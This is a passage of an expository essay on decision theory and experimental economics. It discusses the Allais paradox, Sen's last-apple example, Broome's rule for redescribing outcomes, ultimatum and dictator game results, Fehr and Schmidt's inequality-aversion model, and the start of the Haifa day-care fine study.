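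We can work out how much frustration this explanation needs. Set *u*(0) at 0 and *u*(0.5) at 1, write *v* for *u*(2.5), and let *r* be the utility lost to frustration after G, ignoring the smaller loss after I. Preferring I to H requires *v* > 1.1, and preferring F to G requires *r* > 10*v* − 11. If *v* is 1.2, the frustration must lower utility by more than the half million raises it. If *v* is 1.5, it must lower utility by more than four times that amount. So regret can remove the contradiction, but only for people who dread it intensely or who care little about the extra $2 million.

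Bradley and Stefánsson explain that regret matters less in the second choice because someone who wins nothing with I would very likely have won nothing with H. But if the organisers announce the ticket number, someone who chose I and sees ticket 1 come up knows that H would have paid $500,000. The regret explanation therefore predicts that telling people in advance that they will learn the number would push some of them towards H. Savage's explanation gives no particular reason to expect a shift to avoid regret.

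A bare list of prizes can leave out how the prizes are allocated, as well as how people feel about them. In a case based on work by the economist Peter Diamond, a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, with equal need and equal claims. Many people would rather toss a coin than simply give the kidney to either. If the only outcomes are "Ann gets it" and "Bob gets it", the coin toss's expected utility is the average of their utilities, so it cannot be higher than both. The preference makes sense once "Bob gets it after a fair draw" counts as a different outcome from "Bob gets it because the doctor picked him".

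The philosopher Lara Buchak prefers to change the formula rather than redescribe the outcomes, and adds a function that represents a person's attitude to risk. This accommodates Allais's choices, but Bradley and Stefánsson object that a lottery can never have a higher value than its best prize under Buchak's formula, so the formula cannot account for preferring the coin toss. They propose letting the value of what happens depend on what could have happened instead.

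### The last apple

Lotteries are not needed to raise the problem. A guest at dinner is offered a fruit bowl with one apple left in it, and politely takes nothing. Had there been two apples, the same guest would have taken one. The economist Amartya Sen devised the example, which Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, set out in symbols. If *x* is taking nothing, *y* is taking one apple and *z* is taking the other, and *C* picks out what the guest chooses from each menu, then

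*C*({*x*, *y*}) = {*x*} and *C*({*x*, *y*, *z*}) = {*y*}.

These choices violate a standard consistency condition, usually called condition α, which requires that an option chosen from a menu also be among the person's choices from any smaller menu that contains it. The guest chose *y* over *x* when *z* was available, so removing *z* should not have mattered. No utility function over *x*, *y* and *z* fits these choices, because *U*(*y*) would have to be greater than *U*(*x*) in one case and smaller in the other.

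Yet the guest has done nothing odd. With one apple in the bowl, *y* is "taking the last apple", and with two it is "taking an apple and leaving one". Both choices maximise a utility function that scores these outcomes 1 and 3, and "taking nothing" 2. Sen (1993) concluded more generally in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's aims, values or norms.

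Bossert and Suzumura accept the point but keep more of the old theory. In their version, the guest always prefers an apple to nothing, but a norm rules out taking *y* when it is the last one. The economist then asks whether the guest chooses the best of the remaining options. This treats manners as a constraint, whereas redescription treats them as something the guest cares about, and the two accounts can predict different behaviour. A very hungry guest who merely dislikes taking the last apple might take it, but one who obeys a strict rule would not, unless the rule makes an exception for hunger.

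Either account could also be abused. An economist who can invent norms freely can explain any choices by supposing that a norm forbade everything the person did not choose. Bossert and Suzumura's framework allows almost any norm, so evidence for the norm has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from what guests say about each other afterwards.

Another of Sen's examples breaks the same condition but needs a different fix. Someone accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would have gone home if the acquaintance had offered a choice of tea or cocaine. The visitor would have learned from the longer menu what sort of household this is. Their aims are the same in both cases but their beliefs about having tea there differ, so the economist should correct the incentive analysis.

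The apple example itself might belong in that category. A guest who doesn't care about manners but hopes to be invited again would also leave the last apple. An observer can't tell from the guest's choice at the table whether the motive is manners or another invitation. Leaving the guest alone with the bowl might reveal the motive, much as Azar's envelope would separate fairness from social pressure in tipping.

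### Broome's rule

If redescribing the options can make the guest's choices consistent, it might do the same for anyone's. The British philosopher John Broome raised this worry in *Weighing Goods* (1991) with the case of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences are circular, but Maurice can explain them. He ranks home above Rome because cities bore him, and Rome above mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home because turning it down to stay at home would be cowardly, whereas turning it down for Rome only makes him seem cultured.

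Maurice's preferences are no longer circular if we treat "home" as two outcomes. He ranks home without cowardice first, then Rome, then mountaineering, then home with cowardice. But the same method can remove any circle. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, we can replace A with "A when the alternative is B", ranked first, and "A when the alternative is C", ranked last. If we can always redescribe outcomes this way, transitivity doesn't rule out any pattern of preferences.

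*Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) describes a case where splitting one outcome into two seems plainly wrong. Herb wants only the highest return on his money, yet he prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the thought of owning Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer but likes it when the alternative is Renault. If owning Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer and owning Fiat when Renault is on offer count as different outcomes, Herb's preferences are consistent.

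The money pump is a traditional way to show that Herb has gone wrong. A broker repeatedly offers to swap Herb's shares for ones he prefers, charging a penny each time, until Herb has his original shares back and is three pence poorer. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* notes that a client who sees the whole scheme coming would make the first swap and refuse the second, though a cleverer sequence of offers can still cost him a penny for nothing. Even so, the argument depends on Herb ending up with what he began with. If "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" really is a separate outcome, Herb can reply that he got something he wanted for each penny.

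Broome's solution treats two outcomes as different if and only if they differ in a way that would justify a preference between them. Cowardice could justify a preference, so Maurice may split "home" if staying there really would be cowardly. Herb wants only a high return, so Volkswagen's presence on the menu gives him no reason to value Fiat differently, and he may not split "Fiat". Broome also offered a nearly equivalent rule, which allows any split but requires people to be indifferent between outcomes that do not differ in such a way.

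The drawback of Broome's rule is that someone has to judge which preferences are justified. Many decision theorists follow the Scottish philosopher David Hume in holding that no preference is irrational by itself, and that only combinations of preferences can be. Broome intended his rule to conflict with this view. It is also unclear how the rule applies in some cases. Filipović imagines that Maurice, after refusing to climb a mountain, would spend his day at home watching a documentary about mountains and feel silly. If feeling silly can justify a preference, it is hard to say why Herb's hatred can't. If feeling silly can't justify one, Maurice may wonder why he should ignore something that matters to him.

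Two philosophers have tried to avoid judging people's reasons. James Dreier suggested in 1996 that we ask Maurice whether he would pick home over mountaineering if staying home carried no taint of cowardice, a choice he could never face. Maurice's new ranking commits him to saying yes, so transitivity still constrains him. Filipović replies that Herb could pass an equivalent test without his preferences looking any more sensible. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, argues that decision theory takes as given a description that covers everything the person cares about, and that judging the description belongs to a separate theory. But Herb cares about what else is on offer, so on this view decision theory alone counts him as consistent.

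Filipović concludes that any limit on redescription either leaves the decision to the agent, which permits too much, or overrules the agent, which requires a theory of good reasons. He suggests that we stop splitting outcomes and accept that transitivity is a requirement in some areas of life and not others. But it seems unlikely that anyone could say which areas without some view about good reasons.

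The difficulty is smaller for an economist who wants to predict behaviour, because predictions depend on what people do care about, while Broome's rule concerns what they may rationally care about. A hypothesis about what people care about can be tested as long as the economist states it before looking at the next choice. For example, the hypothesis that guests dislike taking the last item implies that they will also leave the last biscuit, and that they will take the apple if the host brings out another bowl.

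A puzzle about small bets, which the economist Matthew Rabin published in 2000, shows how much can depend on the way outcomes are described. *Dilemmas of an Economic Theorist* (Rubinstein, 2006) gives a version. Suppose a person would turn down an even chance of losing $10 or winning $11 at any level of wealth up to $4,000. If the outcomes in their utility function are levels of total wealth, then at each of those levels the next $11 must be worth less to them than the last $10. The value of a dollar shrinks by at least an eleventh with each further $11, and after another $1,000 it is close to zero. So the same person, starting with $3,000, would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $64,000.

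Hardly anyone would refuse that. The absurdity disappears if the outcomes are described as gains and losses instead of total wealth, because disliking a small loss today then implies nothing about the value of money to a richer person. As Rubinstein observes, the axioms of expected utility theory do not specify which description to use, and textbooks are vague about it. Broome's rule would require us to decide whether it is rational to prefer $3,000 reached by winning to $3,000 reached by losing, but an economist forecasting who will accept the bet only needs to find out whether people have that preference.

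### The claim that everyone is self-interested

Loose description can make a claim about motives meaningless as easily as it can an axiom about consistency. Schlicht and Gelman both complained that if "selfish" means "doing what one prefers", everyone is selfish by definition. In *Adversus Homo Economicus*, Frederick (2013) makes a more detailed version of this objection to the libertarian philosopher Jan Lester, who holds that all agents are self-interested though not necessarily egoistic. Lester allows that people often want to benefit others, but insists that they always act on their strongest desire.

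Whether that is true depends on what "desire" means. If it means a felt craving or urge, counterexamples are easy to find. Frederick drinks a glass of orange juice every morning, often without feeling any desire for it, and sometimes he knows he drank it only because he sees the used glass. Lester could widen "desire" to include whatever a person thinks valuable, but Frederick need not have thought about the juice's value either. Widening it again to include anything a person aims at would cover the juice, but it would reduce the claim to the tautology that people aim at what they aim at.

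Weakness of will raises the same problem for Lester. Someone may think they would be better off not smoking, beg friends to keep cigarettes out of reach, and still smoke one. Lester denies that such people act against their strongest desire, and suggests that those who say they do are insincere. Some may be, but if the only evidence of a smoker's strongest desire is that they smoked, nothing a smoker did could count against the theory.

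The best reply is to give up the slogan that people maximize utility but defend the method, because a utility model gets its content from the particular aims and outcomes the economist specifies. Suppose an economist hypothesizes that a donor wants to vaccinate as many children as possible. The donor should then switch to a charity that vaccinates twice as many for the same money. If they learn about that charity, believe the figures and don't switch, the hypothesis is wrong, even though some other aim, such as loyalty to the first charity, would fit their choice.

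This seems right to me about utility functions, but it doesn't support the claim that everyone is self-interested. The prediction came entirely from the hypothesis about vaccinations, and calling the donor self-interested would have added nothing to it.

### Imagined choices and real ones

Allais's two inequalities would contradict each other even if nobody had ever made the choices. A thought experiment can show what a theory implies, but it can't show how many people choose F and then I, and intuition is a poor guide to the number. Bradley and Stefánsson report that people tend to make both choices, but the review that Mullainathan and Rambachan used as a benchmark found the pattern in only 16 percent of respondents' choices when experimenters paid real money. Few experimenters can afford to pay out $2.5 million, so the review doesn't show what people would do with Allais's own prizes.

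In *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, a book review, Ahmed remarks that a mismatch between Savage's theory and actual practice may not matter if the theory is about how people ought to choose. But the mismatch is a problem for an economist trying to predict behaviour.

Rubinstein found a similar gap between a plausible argument and people's answers. Many behavioural economists think that a delay matters more to people when it is close than when it is far off. If so, most people should prefer $500 in six months and $500 in ten months to $1,000 in eight months, because getting half the money two months earlier should matter more to them than getting the other half two months later. Rubinstein asked people invited to a lecture in 2003, and 54 percent of the 354 who answered chose the single payment. The money was imaginary, so this is weak evidence about what they would choose with real money,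 but better evidence than the argument alone.

Even when a thought experiment shows that a theory has an absurd implication, it may not be clear what to do about it. Rubinstein imagines Adam in Eden, who can't store apples and is impatient: on any day, he would give up two apples tomorrow for one more today. Applying that trade repeatedly, Adam prefers one apple now to an apple a day for two days after a one-day delay, or for four days after a two-day delay, and the number of days doubles with each extra day of delay. After 17 doublings it exceeds the number of days in 120 years, so Adam would give up an apple a day for the rest of his life, starting on day 18, for a single apple now. Letting Adam's preferences change from day to day avoids this conclusion but leads to others just as strange.

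Rubinstein doubts that any set of assumptions avoids absurd results when applied far from the setting it was made for. If he is right, an absurd result matters less than how far the case that produces it is from that setting. An insurer estimating how much cover a household will buy can safely ignore a prize of $10,000 trillion, but it has to consider whether to describe outcomes as total wealth or as gains and losses, because many of its customers would turn down a bet that risks $10 to win $11.

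## Laboratory games about sharing money

Experimenters can pay people real money in situations much like the dinner guest's, where someone decides how much to take and how much to leave for others. They have mostly used three games, each simple enough for narrow self-interest to give an exact prediction. In each game, many players depart from that prediction.

### Three games and the selfish prediction

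In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money with a responder, usually an anonymous stranger. Each gets the proposed share if the responder accepts, and both get nothing otherwise. Suppose they have $10 to divide in whole dollars. A responder who cares only about money accepts $1, because $1 is more than nothing. A proposer who also cares only about money, and expects this, offers $1 and keeps $9.

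This prediction comes from working backwards from the last move. The game has other equilibria, meaning pairs of strategies in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. One example is a responder who plans to refuse anything below $4 and a proposer who offers $4. Güth and Kocher (2013) point out in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* that every possible division is an equilibrium outcome. Game theorists discard most of these equilibria because they rely on an empty threat. A responder who wants only money would take $3 if the proposer offered it.

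In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, divides the money and the other can no longer veto the split, so a selfish dictator gives nothing.

In a public goods game, each player decides how much money to put into a common pool. Suppose four players have $10 each, and the experimenter doubles the pool and shares it equally among them. A player gets back only 50 cents of each dollar they contribute, so a selfish player contributes nothing. If all four are selfish, each finishes with $10, although each would have had $20 if everyone had contributed everything.

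A proposer who offers $4 may be generous or may just fear a rejection, and a contributor in a public goods game may want the group to do well. Neither generosity nor concern for the group explains why a responder would turn down $2, since doing so leaves both players poorer. Güth and Kocher therefore consider rejections a more basic challenge to self-interest than anything people do in those games.

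### Offers and rejections

The German economist Werner Güth planned the first ultimatum experiment in 1977, with a grant of 1,000 marks, and published it in 1982 with Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze. Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, give the main figures. In 21 pairs dividing at most 10 marks, proposers offered 37 percent on average, and seven offered half. When they played again a week later, the average offer fell to 32 percent and only two offered half. These offers were slightly closer to the selfish prediction, but responders turned down 5 of the 21.

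Later experiments, including Thaler and Imas's replications, found the same basic pattern. Güth and Kocher report that average offers are usually 40 to 50 percent, and that responders almost always accept such offers but accept smaller ones less often. Because responders reject some smaller offers, offering 40 or 50 percent also earns the proposer the most money. Proposers could therefore be selfish and correctly guess what responders will do, but that doesn't explain why responders reject smaller offers.

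Slonim and Roth (1998), in *Learning in High Stakes Ultimatum Games*, tested whether people reject small offers because they lose little money by doing so. They ran the experiment in Slovakia, where they could afford to vary the stakes by a factor of 25. Players divided 60, 300 or 1,500 crowns, worth about 2.5, 12.5 or 62.5 hours' wages. Each person kept the same role for ten games but met a new anonymous partner each time. Responders rejected 17.1 percent of offers at the lowest stakes, 12.1 percent at the middle stakes and 8.8 percent at the highest. The gap was wider for offers between 40 and 44.5 percent of the total, where the rejection rates were 23.7, 12.5 and 4.9 percent.

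In the first game, stakes made no significant difference to either offers or rejections. The effect of stakes on rejections became clear only when Slonim and Roth pooled all ten games. Proposers at the higher stakes gradually learned to offer less. Yet four times at the highest stakes, a responder refused at least 600 of the 1,500 crowns (40 percent), which was about 25 hours' wages.

*Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game* (Cameron, 1999) reports games in which students in Indonesia played for up to 200,000 rupiah, about three times what they spent in a month. At the highest stake, proposers offered 42 percent on average, about the same as students playing for 5,000 rupiah, and responders accepted about 90 percent of the offers. When another group played for 200,000 rupiah in imaginary money, responders accepted only 55 percent. People evidently find it easier to reject an insulting offer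 when they lose no real money by doing so, which is a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how they would play.

### Fifteen societies

Nearly all the early players were university students. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) reports results from 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers in 12 countries. The sum to divide was worth one or two days' wages, most people played anonymously, and the researchers excluded anyone who did not seem to understand the rules. Average offers ranged from 26 percent among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58 percent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia, and rejections varied just as much.

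| Group | Average offer | Offers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Hadza (small camp), Tanzania | 27% | 8 of 29 |
| Tsimané, Bolivia | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Gnau, Papua New Guinea | 38% | 10 of 25 |
| Aché, Paraguay | 51% | 0 of 51 |

No society studied fitted the selfish prediction in both roles, proposer and responder. Machiguenga responders behaved almost exactly as narrow self-interest predicts, accepting nearly every offer although more than three quarters were below 30 percent, but their proposers could have offered much less. Hadza proposers offered close to the amount that would earn them most, given how often Hadza responders rejected offers, but the responders gave up money by rejecting them.

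Among the Gnau and their neighbours the Au, responders rejected offers above half about as often as low ones. In these societies, accepting a large gift puts a person in the giver's debt, to be repaid whenever the giver chooses. Henrich and colleagues think players looked for a familiar situation that the game resembled and acted as they would in it. The Orma of Kenya called the public goods game *harambee*, after the village collections that pay for schools and roads, and contributed 58 percent of their money. The Machiguenga, who rarely cooperate outside the family, contributed 22 percent.

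The researchers also ranked the societies by how much people gain from working together and how much they rely on markets. These two rankings accounted for 68 percent of the variation in average offers, while age, sex and wealth did not predict offers. With so few societies, other differences between them could be responsible. Still, the result makes it hard to believe that the games measure a taste for fairness that is the same everywhere.

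### Fehr and Schmidt's model

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed the best-known repair to the utility function in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999). They assumed that people care about their own money but dislike inequality, especially when they have the smaller share. If *n* players receive *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, the utility of player *i* is

*U*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ × (1/(*n* − 1)) × Σ max(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ, 0) − *b*ᵢ × (1/(*n* − 1)) × Σ max(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ, 0),

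where both sums run over the other players.

- *x*ᵢ is the player's own money.
- The term with *a* measures envy. It adds up how far the player is behind each person who has more, divides by the number of other players, and multiplies by the strength of envy.
- The term with *b*, often called guilt, does the same for everyone who has less.

Fehr and Schmidt assume that *b* is no greater than *a*, so being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead by the same amount. They also assume that *b* is at least 0 and less than 1, which rules out players who would throw away a dollar to be less far ahead. If *a* and *b* are both 0, the player cares only about their own money, as economic man does.

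Suppose there is 10 to divide and the proposer offers *s*, which is less than 5. A responder who accepts gets *s* and is behind by 10 − 2*s*, so accepting has a utility of *s* − *a*(10 − 2*s*). Rejecting gives both players nothing and has a utility of 0. The responder therefore rejects if

*s* < *a*(10 − 2*s*), which rearranges to *s* < 10*a*/(1 + 2*a*).

With *a* = 0.5, the threshold is 5/2 = 2.5, so this person refuses 2 and accepts 3. With *a* = 1, the threshold is about 3.33. It rises as *a* increases but never reaches 5.

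In the dictator game, giving away one more dollar costs a dollar and reduces the dictator's lead by two dollars, so it is worthwhile only if *b* is above 0.5. In the public goods game described earlier, contributing a dollar costs 50 cents and reduces the player's lead over each of the others by a dollar. A player with *b* above 0.5 will contribute if the others do. But a few free riders can make contributing unattractive, because contributors then fall behind them.

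With only two added terms, the model also explains why fairness seems to disappear in some markets. Suppose several buyers bid for an object worth the same to all of them, and the highest bidder gets it. Slonim and Roth found that the price quickly rose until the winner had almost nothing left to gain. A buyer who dislikes this unequal result can't prevent it by holding back, because someone else will win. The same people can therefore look fair-minded in one game and selfish in another, without any change in their preferences.

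### Where the model fails

The formula predicts that a dictator gives nothing if *b* is below 0.5 and half if *b* is above 0.5. It allows gifts in between only when *b* is exactly 0.5, which makes the dictator indifferent. But in Henrich and colleagues' study, no Tsimané dictator gave nothing, and the most common gift was 25 percent. The formula also implies that responders accept any offer of half or more, but Au and Gnau responders rejected some of these offers. A curved penalty for inequality would allow gifts between nothing and half, but it would add another parameter to estimate.

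The size of the stakes is another difficulty. The threshold for rejection is *a*/(1 + 2*a*) of any total, so someone who refuses 20 percent of $10 should also refuse 20 percent of $10,000. But Slonim and Roth's responders became more willing to accept the same share as the stakes rose.

The model also leaves out what the proposer could have done instead, as Fudenberg (2006) notes in *Advancing Beyond Advances in Behavioral Economics*. Armin Falk, Fehr and Urs Fischbacher tested whether this matters in 2003 with proposers who had only two possible offers. One was always 8 for the proposer and 2 for the responder. When the alternative was an even split, 44 percent of responders rejected the 8/2 offer. When the alternative was for the proposer to keep all 10, only 9 percent rejected it. Fehr and Schmidt's formula gives the 8/2 division the same utility in both cases. But 18 percent rejected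 it when the proposer had no choice at all, so some responders seem to dislike the outcome itself.

Other economists have put intentions into the utility function. In the model of Martin Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger, which they explain in van Damme, Binmore and colleagues (2014), in *How Werner Güth’s ultimatum game shaped our understanding of social behavior*, a player's utility is

own money + *Y* × (own kindness to the other) × (the other's perceived kindness),

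where *Y* is the strength of the wish to reciprocate. Being unkind to an unkind person multiplies two negative numbers and so raises utility. Kindness depends on what a player intended the other to receive, compared with a midpoint of 5 when there is 10 to divide.

Suppose *Y* is 0.1 and the offer is 3. If the responder thinks that the proposer expected acceptance, the offer looks only mildly unkind (3 − 5 = −2). Rejecting it deprives the proposer of 7, so its utility is 0.1 × (−7) × (−2) = 1.4, and accepting 3 is better. If the responder thinks that the proposer expected a rejection, and so intended to give nothing, the offer looks much worse (0 − 5 = −5). The utility of rejecting it is then 0.1 × (−7) × (−5) = 3.5, which is better than accepting 3. Both outcomes are equilibria. The model describes resentment more plausibly than Fehr and Schmidt's does, but we can't use it to predict whether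 this responder will accept unless we know what the players expect of each other.

In *Experimental Economics: Where Next?* (2010), Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked criticised the way Fehr and Schmidt supported their theory. Fehr and Schmidt had used ultimatum experiments to choose a distribution of *a* and *b* in the population, then used that distribution to explain behaviour in other games. Binmore and Shaked objected that ultimatum data do not determine such a distribution, that later papers by Fehr and Schmidt used a different one, and that they gave too little attention to unfavourable results. Fehr and Schmidt replied that they had wanted to show that one reasonable set of values fits the main pattern in several games, while narrow self-interest does not, and that the later distribution was an openly stated simplification.

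The complaint about the data seems right, at least for *b*. A proposer who offers half may have a *b* above 0.5 or may be selfish and afraid of rejection, and we can't tell which from the offer alone. A better test is to measure a person's *a* and *b* in some games and use them to predict what that person will do in others. When Mariana Blanco, Dirk Engelmann and Hans-Theo Normann did this in 2011, the model predicted the group's overall behaviour reasonably well but did much worse for individuals. That is awkward for a theory about what individuals want, though economists could still use it to forecast averages.

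### Changing the rules slightly

Camerer and Thaler (1995), in *Anomalies*, observed that ultimatum game results hold up well across stakes and nationalities, while dictator game results are sensitive to many details of the design. In 2007 the economist John List showed the extent of this sensitivity by varying the dictator's options. Dictator and recipient each got $5, and the dictator got another $5 to share or keep. In this basic version, 71 percent of dictators gave something. When List told a second group of dictators that they could also take $1 from the recipient, only 35 percent gave anything. In a third group, where dictators could take up to $5, 10 percent gave anything.

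Someone who prefers giving $2 to giving nothing should still prefer it when taking is possible, because nobody has to take. Dictators who would have given nothing might start taking, but the number of givers should not fall. The drop in giving breaks the same consistency condition as Sen's guest, who took an apple only when a second one was in the bowl. The explanation may also be similar, since giving nothing is the meanest act available in the basic game but looks like restraint when the dictator could have taken the other person's money. Many of List's dictators did not take all they could, so self-interest alone does not explain their choices either.

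Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang also made a small change in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007). Their dictators chose between two options:

- A: $6 for the dictator and $1 for the recipient.
- B: $5 for each.

About three quarters chose B. In a second version, the dictator still got $6 from A and $5 from B, but a coin toss had decided whether the recipient's payments were as above or reversed, with $5 from A and $1 from B. Dictators could click a button to find out which, for free. If the payments were reversed, A was better for both players, so a fair-minded dictator could take the $6 without guilt.

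In Fehr and Schmidt's model, anyone who chose B in the open version has a reason to click. B beats A in the open version if 5 > 6 − 5*b*, or *b* > 0.2. Choosing A without looking has an expected utility of ½(6 − 5*b*) + ½(6 − *b*) = 6 − 3*b*. Clicking and then choosing the better option gives ½ × 5 + ½(6 − *b*) = 5.5 − 0.5*b*, which is higher than 6 − 3*b* exactly when *b* > 0.2. So about three quarters should have clicked, but 44 percent did not. When the hidden payments matched those in the open version, fewer than four in ten dictators chose B.

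The original groups were small, with a few dozen dictators at most, but later experiments support the finding. A 2023 review of these experiments by Linh Vu and colleagues found that about 40 percent of people avoided free information about how their choice would affect someone else.

Some of these dictators may care more about seeming fair, to themselves or to others, than about fair outcomes. To test a related idea, Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes in 2006 asked dictators how they would divide $10, then offered them $9 to leave the game without the recipient ever hearing about it. Of 40 dictators, 11 took the $9. A selfish person should prefer to stay and keep all $10, and a person who wants the recipient to have money should stay and share. When recipients would not learn where any money came from, only 1 of 24 dictators took the $9. Adding a motive to the model predicted new behaviour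 here, which adding an arbitrary amount of guilt could not do.

How players get their roles also affects what they do. Güth and Kocher describe experiments by Güth and Reinhard Tietz, who auctioned the roles of proposer and responder. Proposers paid about twice as much for their role as responders did, offered about a third of the money, and rarely proposed an equal split. An equal split seems to appeal to people mainly when the experimenter hands out the money as a gift and nobody has a better claim to it.

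The original 1982 study also included a second game that few people discuss. One player sorted five black and nine white chips into two piles, and the other chose a pile. Every chip was worth 2 to the sorter, while the chooser got 2 for a black chip and 1 for a white one. A selfish sorter puts the colours in separate piles. The chooser then takes the black pile for 10, leaving the sorter 18, or the white pile for 9, leaving the sorter 10. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a chooser takes the white pile if 9 − *a* > 10 − 8*a*, which requires only that *a* be above 1/7. Someone who refuses 2 out of 10 in the ultimatum game has an *a* above 1/3, so the model predicts that they would take the white pile. Yet in a paper with colleagues, Eric van Damme notes that the selfish prediction did much better in this game. He suggests that players had to do some arithmetic to notice that the division was unfair.

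An economist who measured *b* in Dana, Weber and Kuang's open game and used it to predict the hidden one would have expected far too much fairness. Someone who used the behavior of List's third group to predict the basic game would have expected too little. A dictator's choice is evidence about how that person treats a stranger under those rules, with that information and that claim to the money. Inferring a fixed taste for fairness from it assumes that none of these conditions matters.

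### Whether incentives explain the results

One alternative to changing the utility function is to assume that players optimise only approximately. The economist David Levine, who thinks his colleagues have exaggerated the failures of standard theory, argues that many players lose little by departing from its predictions. In *Behavioral Theories I*, a chapter of his book *Is Behavioral Economics Doomed?* (2012), he suggests that psychology matters most when economic incentives are weak. He uses approximate equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy. Levine concedes that this theory "doesn't always yield strong predictions", because many kinds of behaviour can be nearly optimal.

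In 1997, Levine and Drew Fudenberg calculated how much money players lost, separating the losses players could see from those they could not. A proposer who always offers half never finds out whether the responder would have taken 40 percent, so even a selfish proposer might give up money without knowing it. Responders, however, know exactly how much they are refusing. In one set of $10 games played in the United States, rejections cost about 34 cents per player.

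The point about proposers fits the Tsimané, who offered 37 percent on average although nobody rejected an offer. They played only once, so they had no chance to learn how low an offer others would accept. The point also fits the experiment in Slovakia, where proposers gradually offered less when the stakes were high.

Slow learning could delay this discovery for a long time. Binmore, Alvin Roth and Larry Samuelson, in their part of van Damme and colleagues' article, describe a simulation in which players divide $40 and successful strategies spread. The population starts by offering about $33, as if by an odd social custom. Offers barely change for 6,000 rounds, then fall quickly to about $10. Learning is much faster in the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player relative of the public goods game. Roughly half of beginners refuse to cooperate, but more than 90 percent refuse after ten games against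 new opponents. The three attribute the difference partly to the many equilibria of the ultimatum game, since players who start near one have little reason to move.

This explanation works much less well for responders. The 34-cent average is small because most players never face a low offer, but someone who turns down $2 loses the full $2 and knows it. A responder also has little to learn, since the choice is between a stated sum and nothing. In Slonim and Roth's experiment, responders rejected offers of most sizes about as often in later games as in earlier ones. Jack Ochs and Roth found in 1989 that players who could answer a low offer with a counter-offer often rejected it and then proposed a more equal split that gave them less than they had just refused. Henrich and colleagues report that people who have rejected money rarely tell interviewers that they made an error, and instead say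 they had other goals.

Levine is defending equilibrium analysis, which doesn't require responders to be selfish. He writes that selfishness is not a core assumption of economics, and that economists have allowed for concern about others since the nineteenth century. A spiteful responder who knowingly gives up $2 is therefore compatible with equilibrium analysis, though not with narrow self-interest.

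Levitt and List (2006), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Tell Us About the Real World?*, make a different argument. They think that the laboratory itself encourages people to behave well, because participants know that an experimenter is studying them, the stakes are usually small, and students take whatever role the experimenter assigns. They write the utility of an action *a* (not Fehr and Schmidt's envy parameter) as

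*U* = *M*(*a*, *v*, *n*, *s*) + *W*(*a*, *v*).

*W* is the value of the money the action brings, which depends on the stakes *v*. *M* is the action's moral cost or benefit, which depends on the stakes, the social norm *n*, and how closely others are watching, *s*. More scrutiny makes people give up more money to do the right thing. Levitt and List expect money to matter more relative to morality as the stakes rise, which agrees with the Slovak results.

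There is good evidence that scrutiny affects how much dictators give. When Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues ran a dictator game in 1994 in which not even the experimenter could tell who had given what, nearly two thirds of dictators gave nothing. List found something similar among sports card dealers in 2006. In the laboratory, dealers supplied better cards to buyers who offered more. Dealers from out of town, who had little local reputation to protect, mostly stopped doing so when they did not know they were being studied. Laboratory games alone may therefore overstate how much better employees would work in return for generous pay.

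Whether this corrects the incentive analysis depends on why being watched changes behavior. It does if dealers behave well because buyers might complain. But if being watched makes people feel worse about greed, the *M* term is a change to the utility function that varies with the setting. Levitt and List allow for both explanations. Their model is useful for asking where laboratory results will carry over, but without separate measures of norms and scrutiny it can fit almost any amount of giving.

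The experimenter's scrutiny explains gifts better than it explains rejections. When Gary Bolton and Rami Zwick concealed players' choices from the experimenter in a 1995 ultimatum experiment, responders still punished unequal offers. A responder might refuse even an anonymous stranger's insulting offer out of habit, because refusing a bad deal in ordinary life brings better ones later. But someone who keeps refusing after learning that nobody will know, and that the same partner will never return, is motivated by something other than gain.

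CORE Econ's *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* reports that almost half of a group of Kenyan farmers rejected an offer of 30 percent of the sum to be divided. In *Stakes matter in ultimatum games* (2011), Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues report the game with the largest stakes. They ran it in Indian villages, varied the sum by a factor of 1,000, and designed the game to encourage low offers so that responders would have something to reject. According to the blog post *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), responders rejected more than a quarter of the offers when the sum was worth about a month's income, but only 1 of 24 when it was worth about a year's income. An economist who assumed that villagers cared only about money would have predicted nearly every response at the highest stakes, but been wrong more than a quarter of the time when a month's income was at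 stake.

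## The day-care fine and its two explanations

Most agreements leave more unsaid than the rules of a laboratory game, which the experimenter explains in full before play starts. In 1998, parents at a group of private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, had a contract that gave the opening hours as 7:30 to 16:00 but did not specify what would happen if they came late. Economists call this an incomplete contract. When parents were late, a teacher waited with the child. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, report that late pick-ups roughly doubled after they introduced a fine. If parents cared only about their own money and time, the fine should have made them more punctual, because it made lateness more expensive.

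### Twenty weeks in Haifa

The ten centres were in the same part of town and had about 35 children each. Parents paid 1,400 new Israeli shekels (NIS) a month per child, about $380 at the time. Teachers took turns staying behind as part of their job, and parents rarely came after 16:30.

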